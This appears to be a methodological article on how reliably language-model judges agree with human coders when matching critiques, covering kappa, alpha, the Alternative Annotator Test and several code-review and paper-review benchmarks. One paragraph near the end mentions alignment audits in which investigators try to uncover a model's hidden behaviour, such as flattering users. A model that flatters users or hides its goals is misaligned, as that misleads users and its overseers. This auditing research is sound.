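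$$\kappa \approx \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.015} \approx 0.57$$

This is also the model's F1 score for finding matching pairs when the person's verdicts are taken as correct. In this example, kappa is therefore close to a score that a researcher interested in matches would want.

Other coefficients give much higher values because they define chance agreement differently. The oldest, S, treats all labels as equally likely, so the expected agreement is 0.5 and the score is 0.94. AC1 comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet, whose *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* reviews kappa and its limitations. AC1 assumes that coders guess only on some hard items, and it estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly they use the labels. With two labels, the expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "same" verdicts. Here q is 0.035, so the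 expected agreement is 0.068 and AC1 is 0.97.

AC1 may be reasonable when both labels matter equally and most items are easy. It is a poor choice for matching because it can rank a matcher that never finds a match above one that does. The matcher that always answers "different" has an AC1 of 0.969, slightly above the model's 0.968.

The objection to kappa is partly right, because kappa's value depends on how common matches are in the sample. Suppose the model kept the same error rates, missing a third of the true matches and wrongly matching about 2% of the other pairs, but half of the 1,000 pairs were true matches. Percent agreement would fall from 97% to 82%, while kappa would rise from 0.56 to 0.65. The share of the model's matches that are false would fall from 50% to 3%. Two validation studies can therefore report different kappas for equally good matchers, and readers need the full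 table of counts to see why.

### How much agreement is enough?

Two sets of thresholds are in common use. Krippendorff's come from content analysis, and those of Landis and Koch (1977) are popular in medicine.

| Coefficient | Krippendorff | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 to 1 | reliable | almost perfect |
| 0.667 to 0.800 | tentative conclusions only | substantial |
| 0.60 to 0.667 | not reliable | substantial |
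| 0.40 to 0.60 | not reliable | moderate |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | not reliable | fair |
| 0 to 0.20 | not reliable | slight |
| below 0 | not reliable | poor |

The matcher's kappa of 0.56 is "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but unusable on Krippendorff's. Neither scale is based on a calculation of how much harm the errors do. Landis and Koch's positive bands are all 0.20 wide, which looks like a choice made for convenience. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". According to them, Krippendorff's lower limit was originally "highly tentative and cautious", and he later described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard".

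Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned the 0.8 cut-off for computational linguistics, where researchers often use labelled data to train models. In their simulations, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, a model could learn well from very noisy labels if the errors had no pattern, but badly from fairly reliable labels if the errors had one. Similarly, a comparison of two AI reviewers' coverage may still hold if a matcher's false matches fall evenly across them, but if most of the false matches favour one reviewer, that reviewer may undeservedly come out ahead with the same kappa. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures for the two kinds of disagreement.

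The coefficient is also only an estimate, so Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping, or recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. For the newspaper ratings, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The true alpha has an estimated 95% probability of being below 0.80 and about a 1% probability of being below 0.70, so whether the data are good enough depends almost entirely on which minimum the researchers chose.

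For the 1,000 pairs, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.70 around the kappa of 0.56. The interval is wide for so many pairs because kappa depends mostly on the 50 that at least one coder called the same. It should probably be wider still, since the formula assumes that the pairs are independent.

Reliability should be judged by how far coders fall short of perfect agreement. Some studies instead report that agreement is significantly better than chance. Cohen called this trivial as early as 1960, because a useful measurement needs far more than that, and Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant to reliability.

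### The Alternative Annotator Test

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how hard the task is for people. If two specialists agree at a kappa of only 0.60, a model that reaches 0.56 with one of them may be almost as good as a third specialist. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator (their word for a coder). The test needs at least three people, and Calderon et al. recommend having them label 50 to 100 items.

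The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say Ana. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as Ana.
2. Calculate ρ<sup>f</sup>, the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and ρ<sup>h</sup>, the proportion on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
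3. Test whether ρ<sup>f</sup> is significantly greater than ρ<sup>h</sup> − ε, where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this with each of the other people left out, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people against whom the model succeeded. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

If ρ<sup>h</sup> is 0.90 and ρ<sup>f</sup> is 0.80, then with an ε of 0.2 the model only has to beat 0.70, and it will succeed against Ana if there are enough items. Lowering ε to 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.85, and the model fails.

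Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most and tend to be the most reliable. In their experiments, the models passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost all of them when it was below 0.05, so the choice of ε can decide the result. Basing ε on cost also mixes cost with accuracy, because a matcher can pass more easily when the experts are expensive, even if it makes just as many false matches.

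Rare labels are a problem for this test too. Suppose each of three people calls 3% of pairs the same, and a matcher always answers "different". It ties with any one of them on at least 97% of pairs, so that person's lead is at most three percentage points. With enough pairs, the matcher easily passes at an ε of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and their own data include an example. People gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-v3 passed on that aspect because it gave the top score about as often as they did, although its overall scores correlated only weakly with theirs.

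To correct for this, they weight each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that "same" and "different" count equally overall. If the person left out recognises two thirds of the pairs that the others call the same, the constant matcher now scores about 33 points lower than that person and fails even at an ε of 0.2. But the weighting makes the test less precise. By their formula, 1,000 pairs with 30 matches give only as much precision as about 116 equally weighted pairs. At that rate of matches, a sample of 100 pairs would contain about three.

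The original test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is impractical when critiques come from many specialised fields. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement, measured as 1 − α, by at most 10%.

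Alpha corrects for chance, so a matcher that gives every pair the same answer should fail this version without any special weighting. Suppose three people have an alpha of 0.60 and each call 3% of pairs the same. Replacing one of them with a matcher that always answers "different" would reduce alpha to about 0.29, below the minimum of 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of which involved matching critiques. With the best prompting method for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, but on some datasets no model passed. They could check the test itself on one image dataset, which had correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less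 accurate ones did.

A pass means that the model is about as good as another person from the same group, so a pass means little if the group is unreliable. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which is still far below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. Neither version can detect a mistake that the people and the model share.

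### Questions to ask of a validation study

- Did the people and the model use the same written match rule, and was it final before the test began?
- Who were the human coders, how many were there, and did they work without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's?
- Did anyone check how reliably the reviews were divided into critiques?
- How did the researchers choose the pairs, and how many did people call the same?
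- Do they give the full table of counts, so that readers can work out the rates of false and missed matches?
- Which agreement coefficient do they report, with what confidence interval, and how well do people agree with each other on the same pairs?
- What would a matcher that always answers "different" have scored?
- Do the errors favour any of the critics under comparison?
- Does the test include pairs whose correct verdict is known without relying on the coders?

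## How well do models recognise a critique of an already known flaw?

Matching is easiest when the reference critique describes one specific, already documented flaw. The matcher only has to decide whether a new critique describes that flaw, without having to work out what is wrong with the code or the paper.

Several teams have compared models with people on this task, including Zeng and colleagues for their benchmark of 1,000 pull requests. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 code reviews that each took several rounds of comments and revisions. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traces known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. Outside code review, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests whether models notice impossible statistics, and *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) hides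 errors in machine-learning papers.

| Study | Material coded | Human coders | Agreement among people | Agreement of models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 100 code reviews | 3 | kappa at least 0.71 | kappa at least 0.71 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10% of the models' review comments | 4 | not given for hits | weighted kappa 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Pradhan and Goley | 100 critiques of statistical claims | 1 | not measurable | kappa 0.90 |
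| Pereira and colleagues | 60 code-review comments | 3 | 48% to 75% | 71.7% with the majority |
| Xi and colleagues | 285 attempts to find a hidden error | 3, with 2 per paper | alpha 0.73 | alpha 0.93 where people agreed |

These figures are hard to compare directly, because the teams used different coefficients, different units and, in one case, only the easier items.

### Hits in code review

In Zeng and colleagues' test, three experts and three model judges decided which of the known problems each review had caught. The model judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a majority vote over three runs of Flash. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of coders, human or model. The team calls this almost perfect agreement, but 0.71 is only "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and supports only tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. The highest value, 0.87,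 was between the two Gemini models, so it doesn't measure agreement with people.

The test probably contained few hits. The benchmark's pull requests average just under one known problem each, because half have none, and the AI reviewers typically caught about a fifth of the problems. If the 100 reviews were typical, they covered about 95 known problems, and about 20 of them were hits. A matcher that never reported a hit would then have agreed with the experts almost 80% of the time, which makes the team's figure of about 90% agreement less impressive. A kappa of 0.75 on a sample like this would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.92.

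Zeng and colleagues also had three experts choose the better review in each of 1,000 pairs. A judge that counted hits and false alarms agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.62, about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.56 to 0.63). When the same model instead scored each review from 1 to 10, kappa was 0.31 to 0.45. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, did worse than chance, at about −0.35 to −0.41. This supports ranking reviews by hits and false alarms, although a judge could get many individual matches wrong and still usually pick the better review.

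Zheng and colleagues had four senior developers label the hit rate of sampled reviews, which is the share of known defects each review caught. They compared these labels with automatic scores using a quadratically weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Two measures of word overlap reached only 0.21 and 0.27. Model judges that checked for these hits reached 0.67 (Gemini 3 Pro), 0.70 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 0.73 (GPT-5.2 Pro). All three model values are above Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667, Gemini's only just, and below 0.80.

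Agreement on hit rates is also weaker evidence than agreement on matches, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a pull request has two known defects and a review catches only the first, but the judge credits it with only the second. The judge and the developers then both record a hit rate of 50%. The weighted kappa counts this as perfect agreement even though both of the judge's verdicts are wrong. The benchmark averages 2.37 defects per task, so this could happen fairly often.

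Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 between two developers, but it measures agreement on the answer key. The developers checked whether each defect card, a structured description of one defect, was accurate. The corresponding kappa for Zeng and colleagues' key was 0.66, and in both projects people settled their differences by discussion. Both teams had also discarded every case in which three runs of a model disagreed about the defects. That probably made the keys more accurate, but it also removed ambiguous flaws, which would be the hardest to match.

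### A strict judge of impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley report the highest kappa for a complete sample, 0.90, but their only human coder was one of the two authors. In this part of their study, language models reviewed statistical claims one at a time. One claim gave a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which was 50 to 60 times too narrow for the sample size. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

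Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a description of the flaw and judged whether each review identified it. The author labelled 100 of the reviews using the same description, without seeing the model's labels. They agreed that 39 reviews identified the flaw and 56 did not. The author thought the other five also identified it, but the model did not.

Pradhan and Goley conclude from this that the judge is systematically stricter than a person and that their detection rates are therefore lower bounds. They may be right, but five disagreements are weak evidence, because all five would fall on the same side one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to go either way. The judge made no false matches among the 56 reviews that the author rejected, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

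The sample may also have contained many easy cases. It covered six ways of presenting a claim, and only three of them include a planted flaw. If half of the 100 reviews were about claims with no planted flaw, the author and the judge had little to disagree about in those 50. In the other 50, they would have agreed on 39 hits and six misses and disagreed on five. That gives a kappa of about 0.65, much lower than the kappa for all 100 reviews, even though the judge's errors are the same.

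The study also includes a similar task without a key. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the reasoning that models wrote while weighing several sources, and labelled the models' attitude towards each source. An author again coded 100 cases. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 across five labels, and was 0.46 for whether the reasoning questioned the source. The author alone marked questioning in 11 cases, and the judge alone in eight. The lack of a key probably explains part of the lower agreement, but the judge was also a smaller model, and the texts were less direct than reviews.

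### Can a model replace one of three developers?

Pereira and colleagues build their answer key from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes from Python projects. For each fix, they use the project's version history to find the pull request that introduced the faulty lines, and they keep the bug only if there is exactly one. Claude Opus 4.5 removes bugs that a careful review could not have prevented and describes each remaining bug in under 100 words, focusing on the root cause. This leaves 584 bugs, of which 174 come from a part of SWE-Bench that people had already checked.

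These bugs are better references than human reviewers' comments, because each one caused a problem that a developer later fixed. A judge reads every comment from an AI reviewer and labels it a bug hit, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The detection rate is the share of pull requests with at least one hit. Averaged over three judges, the best AI reviewers detected about 33% of the 174 bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, detected 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful.

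Two software engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments from a single AI reviewer to check one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude agreed with the majority of the three on 43 comments, or 71.7%. Pairs of developers gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. These figures don't show that Claude did as well as a person, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one individual.

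The published percentages contain enough information to reconstruct a fairer comparison. Claude agreed with at least one developer on 71.7% of comments, with at least two on the same 71.7%, and with all three on 28.3%. On 63% of comments, exactly one of the four coders disagreed with the rest. Together, these figures imply the following counts:

| Labels given by the four coders | Comments |
|---|---|
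| All three developers and Claude agreed | 17 |
| Claude and two developers agreed, and one developer differed | 26 |
| All three developers agreed, and Claude differed | 12 |
| Two developers agreed, and the third developer and Claude each chose another label | 5 |

Two developers agreed with each other on about 66% of comments on average, and Claude agreed with an individual developer on about 57%. Claude also gave a different label on 12 of the 29 comments on which the developers were unanimous. These were presumably among the clearer cases, so human disagreement cannot explain Claude's errors there.

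These percentages are not corrected for chance. Claude used the three labels almost equally often, so it would agree with anyone on about a third of comments by chance. Its kappa with the majority is therefore roughly 0.57, which is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. By the same rough calculation, the pair of developers who agreed on 48% of comments had a kappa of about 0.2, so the group's labels are a poor standard for judging a model.

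Pereira and colleagues also ran the Alternative Annotator Test, in which ε is the allowance for the model's lower cost. Claude's winning rate was 0% when ε was 0.2 or less, 67% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.5. They conclude that Claude is a statistically justified substitute for an individual expert once the cost of experts is taken into account.

This conclusion depends on an unusually generous allowance. With an allowance of 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts, Claude beat none of the three developers and so failed the test. A pass at 0.3 or 0.5 is weak evidence, because few models fail at those values.

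In the reconstructed counts, the developers' average lead over Claude on the test's measure is about 11 points. With only 60 comments, the test has little power to show that a lead of that size is below 20 points, so failing it does not establish that Claude is 20 points worse than a developer. Compared with the developer who agreed most with the other two, however, Claude did worse on at least 12 of the 60 comments and better on none, so its deficit was at least 20 points.

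Pereira and colleagues argue that 60 comments were enough because the winning rate levelled off when they repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 60. That would happen with almost any dataset, because a sample of 55 comments drawn from 60 is nearly the whole set and will give a similar result. The team would have to label another 60 comments to learn whether they would give the same answer.

The three-label test is also harder than the detection rate requires. To calculate that rate, a judge only needs to separate hits from everything else, so confusing a valid suggestion with noise does not affect the result. Claude agreed well with the developers on hits, and most of its remaining errors were hits that it labelled as valid suggestions. These missed matches would make the AI reviewers look worse than they are.

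Even a few false matches could have the opposite effect, because one hit is enough for a pull request to count. The tested reviewer wrote about nine comments per pull request. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of non-matching comments as hits, and the errors were independent, it would credit the reviewer with about 17% of the bugs it missed. A sample of 60 comments is too small to rule out an error rate of 2%.

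### Finding the right passage in a paper

Xi and colleagues match critiques by location. They had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alter papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, by inserting errors that undermine a central claim. The benchmark has 713 altered papers with one inserted error each. Some original papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. An AI reviewer reads an altered paper and returns up to ten excerpts it considers seriously wrong, most serious first.

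The reviewer gets credit if any excerpt passes either of two checks. One check counts the words that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the excerpt into a passage from the key. If d is that number and the longer text has m words, the similarity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{d}{m}$$

The excerpt passes if its similarity, S, is above 0.5. The program also tries runs of consecutive sentences within each text, so that an excerpt can match part of a longer passage. In the other check, a language model decides whether the two texts come from the same place in the paper. In one example, Grok 4 earns credit because an excerpt has a similarity of 0.62, although it had failed the language model's check.

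Three graduate-level researchers helped to validate the method on 29 papers, with two of them coding each paper. The two coders agreed on 253 of 285 attempts to find an error, for an alpha of 0.73. Xi and colleagues then compared the automatic method with the coders on those 253 attempts only. The method accepted six attempts that the coders had rejected and rejected one that they had accepted, for an alpha of 0.93.

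This second value is too high to describe the whole task, because it leaves out the 32 attempts on which people disagreed. When two people disagree about whether an attempt succeeded, the method must agree with exactly one of them. With those attempts included, its alpha with an individual coder would be about 0.80, which is still good and slightly better than the agreement between the people.

The team also followed good practice by choosing the method on 20 papers outside the benchmark. It is also reassuring that human reviewers of 59 papers judged 90% of the errors inserted by Gemini and 97% of those inserted by GPT 5 to be real scientific errors.

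### Why an answer key helps

The studies so far compare different tasks, so they cannot isolate the effect of the key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) changed the key and kept the task the same. Its judges graded answers to exam-style questions. This differs slightly from matching critiques, but both involve comparing a new text with a reference.

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the team added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200. Three human annotations of each answer provided the standard, and one mistake anywhere made an answer wrong. Krumdick and colleagues then had language models grade the answers with different keys. On questions that GPT-4o was able to answer, agreement with the human graders was as follows:

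| Key given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Answer written by a person | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| No key | 0.46 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0.21 |

A correct answer key raised kappa by 0.15 to 0.23 compared with no key. An irrelevant answer made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the information in the key, not just from having something to compare with. The key also mattered more than the size of the judge, since Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with human answers than GPT-4o could without them.

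Without a correct key, a judge has to solve the problem itself. Krumdick and colleagues found high agreement in that case only on questions that the judge could answer. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct answer from a pair, using its own wrong answers as the key, its kappa with people was only 0.16. A judge asked whether a critique of a proof is correct would face the same difficulty, because it would struggle to recognise a correctly identified error that it couldn't find itself.

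A same-issue verdict avoids most of this difficulty because the key already explains the flaw, though the judge must still understand both texts. The results of Pereira and colleagues fit this explanation. Their three judges' detection rates for the same reviewer differed by at most about nine percentage points, while the judges' estimates of how many comments were useful differed by as much as 59 points.

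Even so, a kappa of 0.69 with a human-written key is far from perfect, and Krumdick and colleagues had already removed the 14% of answers on which people reached no clear verdict. Agreement on all the answers would probably have been lower.

### When the key is wrong or vague

The kappa of 0.21 for wrong keys means judges often followed the key instead of the facts. A matcher is supposed to follow the key, since its task is to decide whether a critique describes the recorded flaw. But if the key misdescribes a bug, even a perfect matcher will record a miss for a critique that describes the bug correctly.

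Models can make many mistakes when they write answer keys. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Claude probably made fewer mistakes when it wrote the bug descriptions in CR-Bench-v2, because GPT-4 is an old model and describing a bug from its fix is easier than solving a problem from scratch. But any mistakes in those descriptions would affect every reviewer's detection rate.

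A correct answer key can also contain too little information. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) use papers withdrawn from a public archive by their authors, with those authors' comments as the key. Many comments mention only "some mistakes", so Zhang and Abernethy kept those that specify the error. This left 1,225 of 6,018 candidates, and 245 of those formed the test set. Some of the remaining comments still give little more detail than that Lemma 2 contains a crucial error.

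Each AI reviewer could report up to five problems per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then judged whether each problem was exactly the one in the author's comment, and it counted as a hit only if both said yes. Zhang and Abernethy could not recruit experts to check these verdicts, so there is no measure of how often the judges agree with humans. The two judges differed widely. Gemini found a hit in o3's reviews for 80.4% of the papers, while o3 found one for 50.2%.

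Some of this gap comes from how each judge handled missing information. The judges saw the author's comment and the problem reported by the AI reviewer, but not the paper. In one case, the author blamed equation 13, and the reviewer had found a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Neither judge could look up equation 13, but Gemini considered it "extremely likely" that the two equations were the same. o3 more closely followed the instruction to answer no unless certain. Giving the judges the paper would have settled this case, but it would not help when a comment names a lemma without explaining what is wrong with it.

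### Right place, wrong cause

Even a precise key doesn't specify how much of the flaw a critique must describe. For example, when a developer removes a database index, the web framework Django looks for an index on the relevant columns. If the same columns also have a rule that their values must be unique, the search returns two results and the program crashes. The fix for this bug is to ignore the uniqueness rule in the search.

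Suppose an AI reviewer points to the same line but writes that the search will fail if the columns have no index. This reviewer has found the right place but given the wrong cause. Another reviewer writes that the function crashes when the search returns more than one result. That comment correctly describes the symptom, but it doesn't explain why there would be two results. A developer who read it might suppress the error and leave the index in the database.

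Under a rule based on fixes, neither comment should count as a match. Pereira and colleagues' standard prompt is looser and counts any comment that "identifies or relates to" the known bug as a hit, so a judge could reasonably accept the description of the symptom and perhaps even the wrong cause. They also tested stricter and more lenient prompts, but compared the human coders' labels only with verdicts from the standard one.

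*FLAWS* gives an AI reviewer full credit for finding the right passage, even if it misidentifies the error there. The reviewer must explain the error, but the automatic checks ignore the explanation, and the instructions forbid the judging model to consider whether the identified error is correct. For example, if someone has weakened an assumption in a proof and the reviewer quotes that sentence because it thinks a symbol is undefined, it still gets credit. This is defensible for Xi and colleagues' purpose, because they want to direct human reviewers to suspicious passages, and a person who reads the sentence closely may notice the real error. Their best result, 39.1% for GPT 5 with ten excerpts, is therefore an estimate of how often the model points to the right passage, and it could understand the error less often.

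Pradhan and Goley apply a stricter rule, under which a review that raises general concerns about a claim gets no credit unless it names the specific flaw. They needed this rule because the models criticised everything, so a judge that accepted general doubts would have given them nearly perfect scores. The rule also creates borderline cases, such as a review that calls a confidence interval surprisingly narrow without saying it is impossible.

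The same problem is probably worse in alignment audits such as the AuditBench experiments, where a judge decides whether any of an investigator's ten predictions captures a model's hidden behaviour. If that behaviour is flattery, an investigator might predict that the model agrees with users' political opinions. Flattery would produce this symptom, but a narrower political bias could equally produce it. A behaviour has no line number or fix to help the judge decide, and ten predictions give the judge ten chances to make a false match. The human checks on code, statistics and papers don't cover this kind of verdict, so their kappas are not evidence that a judge would be equally reliable in an audit.

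## How well do models match two free-form critiques?

Without an answer key, a pipeline has to compare one open-ended review with another. A good answer key describes each flaw carefully, but a reviewer may only hint at a problem, mix it with praise or spread it over two paragraphs. A model that is good at matching reviews to known flaws may therefore not be as good at matching two reviews, and few studies have compared models' judgments on this harder task with people's.

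### GPT-4 as a matcher in 2023

Several later pipelines follow the method of Liang and colleagues. GPT-4 first listed the criticisms in each review. It then compared the lists from two reviews and returned the matching pairs, with an explanation for each. In early trials it matched comments too readily, so the team had it rate the similarity of each match from 5 ("somewhat related") to 10. They discarded matches rated 5 or 6, which did not always fit human judgement.

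The test of the matching used 332 pairs consisting of a GPT-4 review and a human review, and 428 pairs of human reviews. Pairing every comment in one review with every comment in the other gave 12,035 comment pairs, which three of the paper's co-authors labelled without looking at GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4's precision was 0.777 (the share of its matches that the co-authors also labelled as matches), its recall was 0.878 (the share of the co-authors' matches that it found), and its F1 was 0.824. These figures measure how well GPT-4 matched comments, not the quality of the reviews it wrote.

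About 22% of GPT-4's matches were therefore false, and it missed about 12% of the true ones. These errors partly cancel in the total number of matches. For every 100 matches the coders found, GPT-4 found 88 and added 25 false ones, for a total of 113. Assuming overlap rises in proportion to the number of matches, the 30.85% overlap between GPT-4 and a human reviewer of Nature-family papers would have been about 27% if the coders had done the matching.

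The F1 of 0.824 is a good average, but it combines pairs that include a GPT-4 review with pairs of human reviews, so it doesn't show whether errors were equally common in both. Unequal errors could distort the study's main comparison, in which two human reviewers overlapped by 28.58%. If precision was 75% for pairs with a GPT-4 review and 80% for pairs of human reviews, with the same recall, the corrected overlaps would be 26.4% and 26.0%, and the gap would almost disappear. If the two precisions were swapped, the gap would grow to nearly four points.

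### How well did the coders agree?

Liang and colleagues collected three labels for each of 800 comment pairs, and any two coders agreed on 89.8% of them. They do not report a kappa, but their other figures are enough for a rough estimate. GPT-4 had labeled half of the pairs as matches and half as non-matches. The coders probably labeled about 39% of the pairs as matches, so they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.79, just below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80.

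Kappa could be different in an ordinary sample. The average review pair produced about 16 comment pairs, so each review had roughly four comments. With an overlap near 30%, only about one comment pair in thirteen would be a match. Kappa then depends heavily on how often the coders disagreed about the pairs that GPT-4 had rejected, which can't be determined from the 89.8% figure. It would be about 0.88 if they never disagreed about those pairs, but about 0.53 if they disagreed about 5% of them.

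On the 800 selected pairs, individual coders reached an F1 of 88.7% against the majority of the three, and GPT-4 would have reached about 87%. The estimate for GPT-4 is higher than its 82.4% because the sample contains few rejected pairs and so leaves out most missed matches. The coders' scores were also helped by the fact that each coder's own vote counted toward the majority. GPT-4 may therefore have matched comments almost as well as one of the co-authors, though people outside the project might have applied the rule differently.

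All these error rates come from one study of a model that is more than three years old. Newer models could be much better.

### Reviews of different papers

Liang and colleagues ran a second check that needs no human labels. They compared GPT-4's review of one paper with human reviews of another from the same journal and broad field, where few real matches should exist. Overlap fell from 30.85% for reviews of the same paper to 0.43%. For ICLR, where the papers are more alike, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. Gusev ran a similar check using four newer models to measure overlap, and found 0.4% to 1.0% between reviews of different papers.

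The shuffling check would expose a matcher that pairs up any two generic remarks, but it is much less useful for finding other false matches. If 22% of GPT-4's matches were false, those false matches contributed roughly seven points to the 30.85% overlap, about sixteen times the 0.43% found after shuffling. Most false matches must therefore involve two critiques of the same paper that are close in topic but raise different issues.

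### Errors made before matching begins

Splitting reviews into critiques looks like the easier step. Liang and colleagues report that GPT-4 extracted comments from 639 reviews with a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.960. Two co-authors checked its lists against the reviews, but they corrected those lists instead of making their own, so they may have accepted divisions they would not have chosen themselves.

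Even small extraction errors add to matching errors, because a pipeline can match a shared issue only if it has extracted that issue from both reviews. If the errors are independent, the whole pipeline finds

$$0.960 \times 0.960 \times 0.878 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of shared issues. The matching test alone gives 88% because the coders judged comments that GPT-4 had already extracted. An issue missing from either list could not count as a missed match.

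Gusev tested extraction against divisions that people had made independently. GPT-6 Luna copies a quotation from the review for each critique it extracts. In the first set, Kim and colleagues had split 218 reviews into 1,930 critiques by hand, and 96.7% of those critiques contained at least one of the model's quotations. In the second, experts had marked 168 weaknesses in machine-learning reviews, and 94.2% of those contained at least one.

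Those are good results for finding criticism, but they don't establish that the model divides it into separate critiques the way people do. If a person records one critique and the model splits it into three, the result still counts as a success on the test. When Luna and another model extracted critiques from the same reviews, the words they quoted overlapped with an F1 of only 78.5%. Some of this difference may be harmless, since one model may quote a longer passage for the same point.

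Coverage also depends on how the text is divided into critiques. In one of Jin's papers, the first extraction produced 16 human critiques, and a later quality check merged overlapping ones to leave 14. An AI reviewer that matched six of them would cover 38% of the first list and 43% of the second, if none of the six were merged. Merging critiques requires judging whether they raise the same issue, so a pipeline can make errors in that judgment before the matching step begins.

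Extraction can also misrepresent a reviewer's main point. Jin describes an AI review of a benchmark for web agents, which are AI systems that operate websites. The review argued that most of the agents were incapable of completing harmful tasks rather than safe, and that the paper should reframe its main finding. The extracted critique was instead a request for more experiments on attack strategies, taken from an adjacent part of the review. A matcher could judge that critique correctly and still give the wrong answer about the reviewer's main point, and checking its verdicts on the extracted text alone would not reveal the mistake.

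Such cases seem uncommon. Human auditors rated 51 of 54 lists of AI critiques and 16 of 18 lists of human critiques satisfactory, and they found no critique that lacked support in the source. The faulty example came from a system whose reviews contain messages between its component agents, which makes the reviews unusually hard to split.

### Jin's match graph

Jin compared reviews by four AI systems with the official record for 48 papers on AI safety. Each comparison produced a match graph, with human critiques on one side, AI critiques on the other, and labelled links between matching critiques.

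A system based on Claude rewrites each critique as one sentence that states the defect. It looks for possible matches from human to AI critiques and back, then applies the fix test. A model from another developer, GPT-5.4 Pro, checks the exact and partial matches and looks for missed ones. It receives the critiques, supporting quotations, and 32 worked examples of correct and incorrect labels, but not the reviewing systems' scores. Jin applies GPT-5.4 Pro's corrections before calculating any results.

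The most prominent reliability figure, a kappa of 0.918, comes from two runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the same 191 candidate matches from nine papers. The paper cites it as validation across model families, but both runs used the same model. They gave the same label 96.9% of the time, which is evidence that the labels are stable but not that they are accurate.

The accuracy figures are lower. On papers that Jin had set aside for testing, 75.4% of the labels were correct before any check. Accuracy was 76.2% after GPT-5.4 Pro checked them using an earlier set of 19 worked examples, and 88.5% when it used 32. Most of the improvement therefore came with the 13 new examples, eight of which contrasted critiques of different scope.

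Even 88.5% may be too high. No whole number of correct labels out of 191 gives 76.2%, so Jin probably left some candidates out of the calculation. If those were the ambiguous ones, accuracy on the full set would be lower. These figures also cover only links the system had already proposed, so they don't measure how many matches it missed.

The finding about scope comes from a different set of papers. In an earlier audit of 684 links from 32 papers, used to develop the method, Jin counted 56 errors:

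| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| One critique adds further demands to the other's complaint | 33 |
| Confusing the range of tests with the way they were done | 6 |
| Confusing two related topics | 5 |
| Confusing poor writing with a problem of substance | 5 |
| Comparing the critiques' severity wrongly | 4 |
| Confusing different problems in the same theory | 3 |

Scope inflation, in the first row, makes up 59% of the errors. It was most common in complaints about how rigorous an evaluation was. When such a complaint added further demands, the system mislabelled 18 of 28 links.

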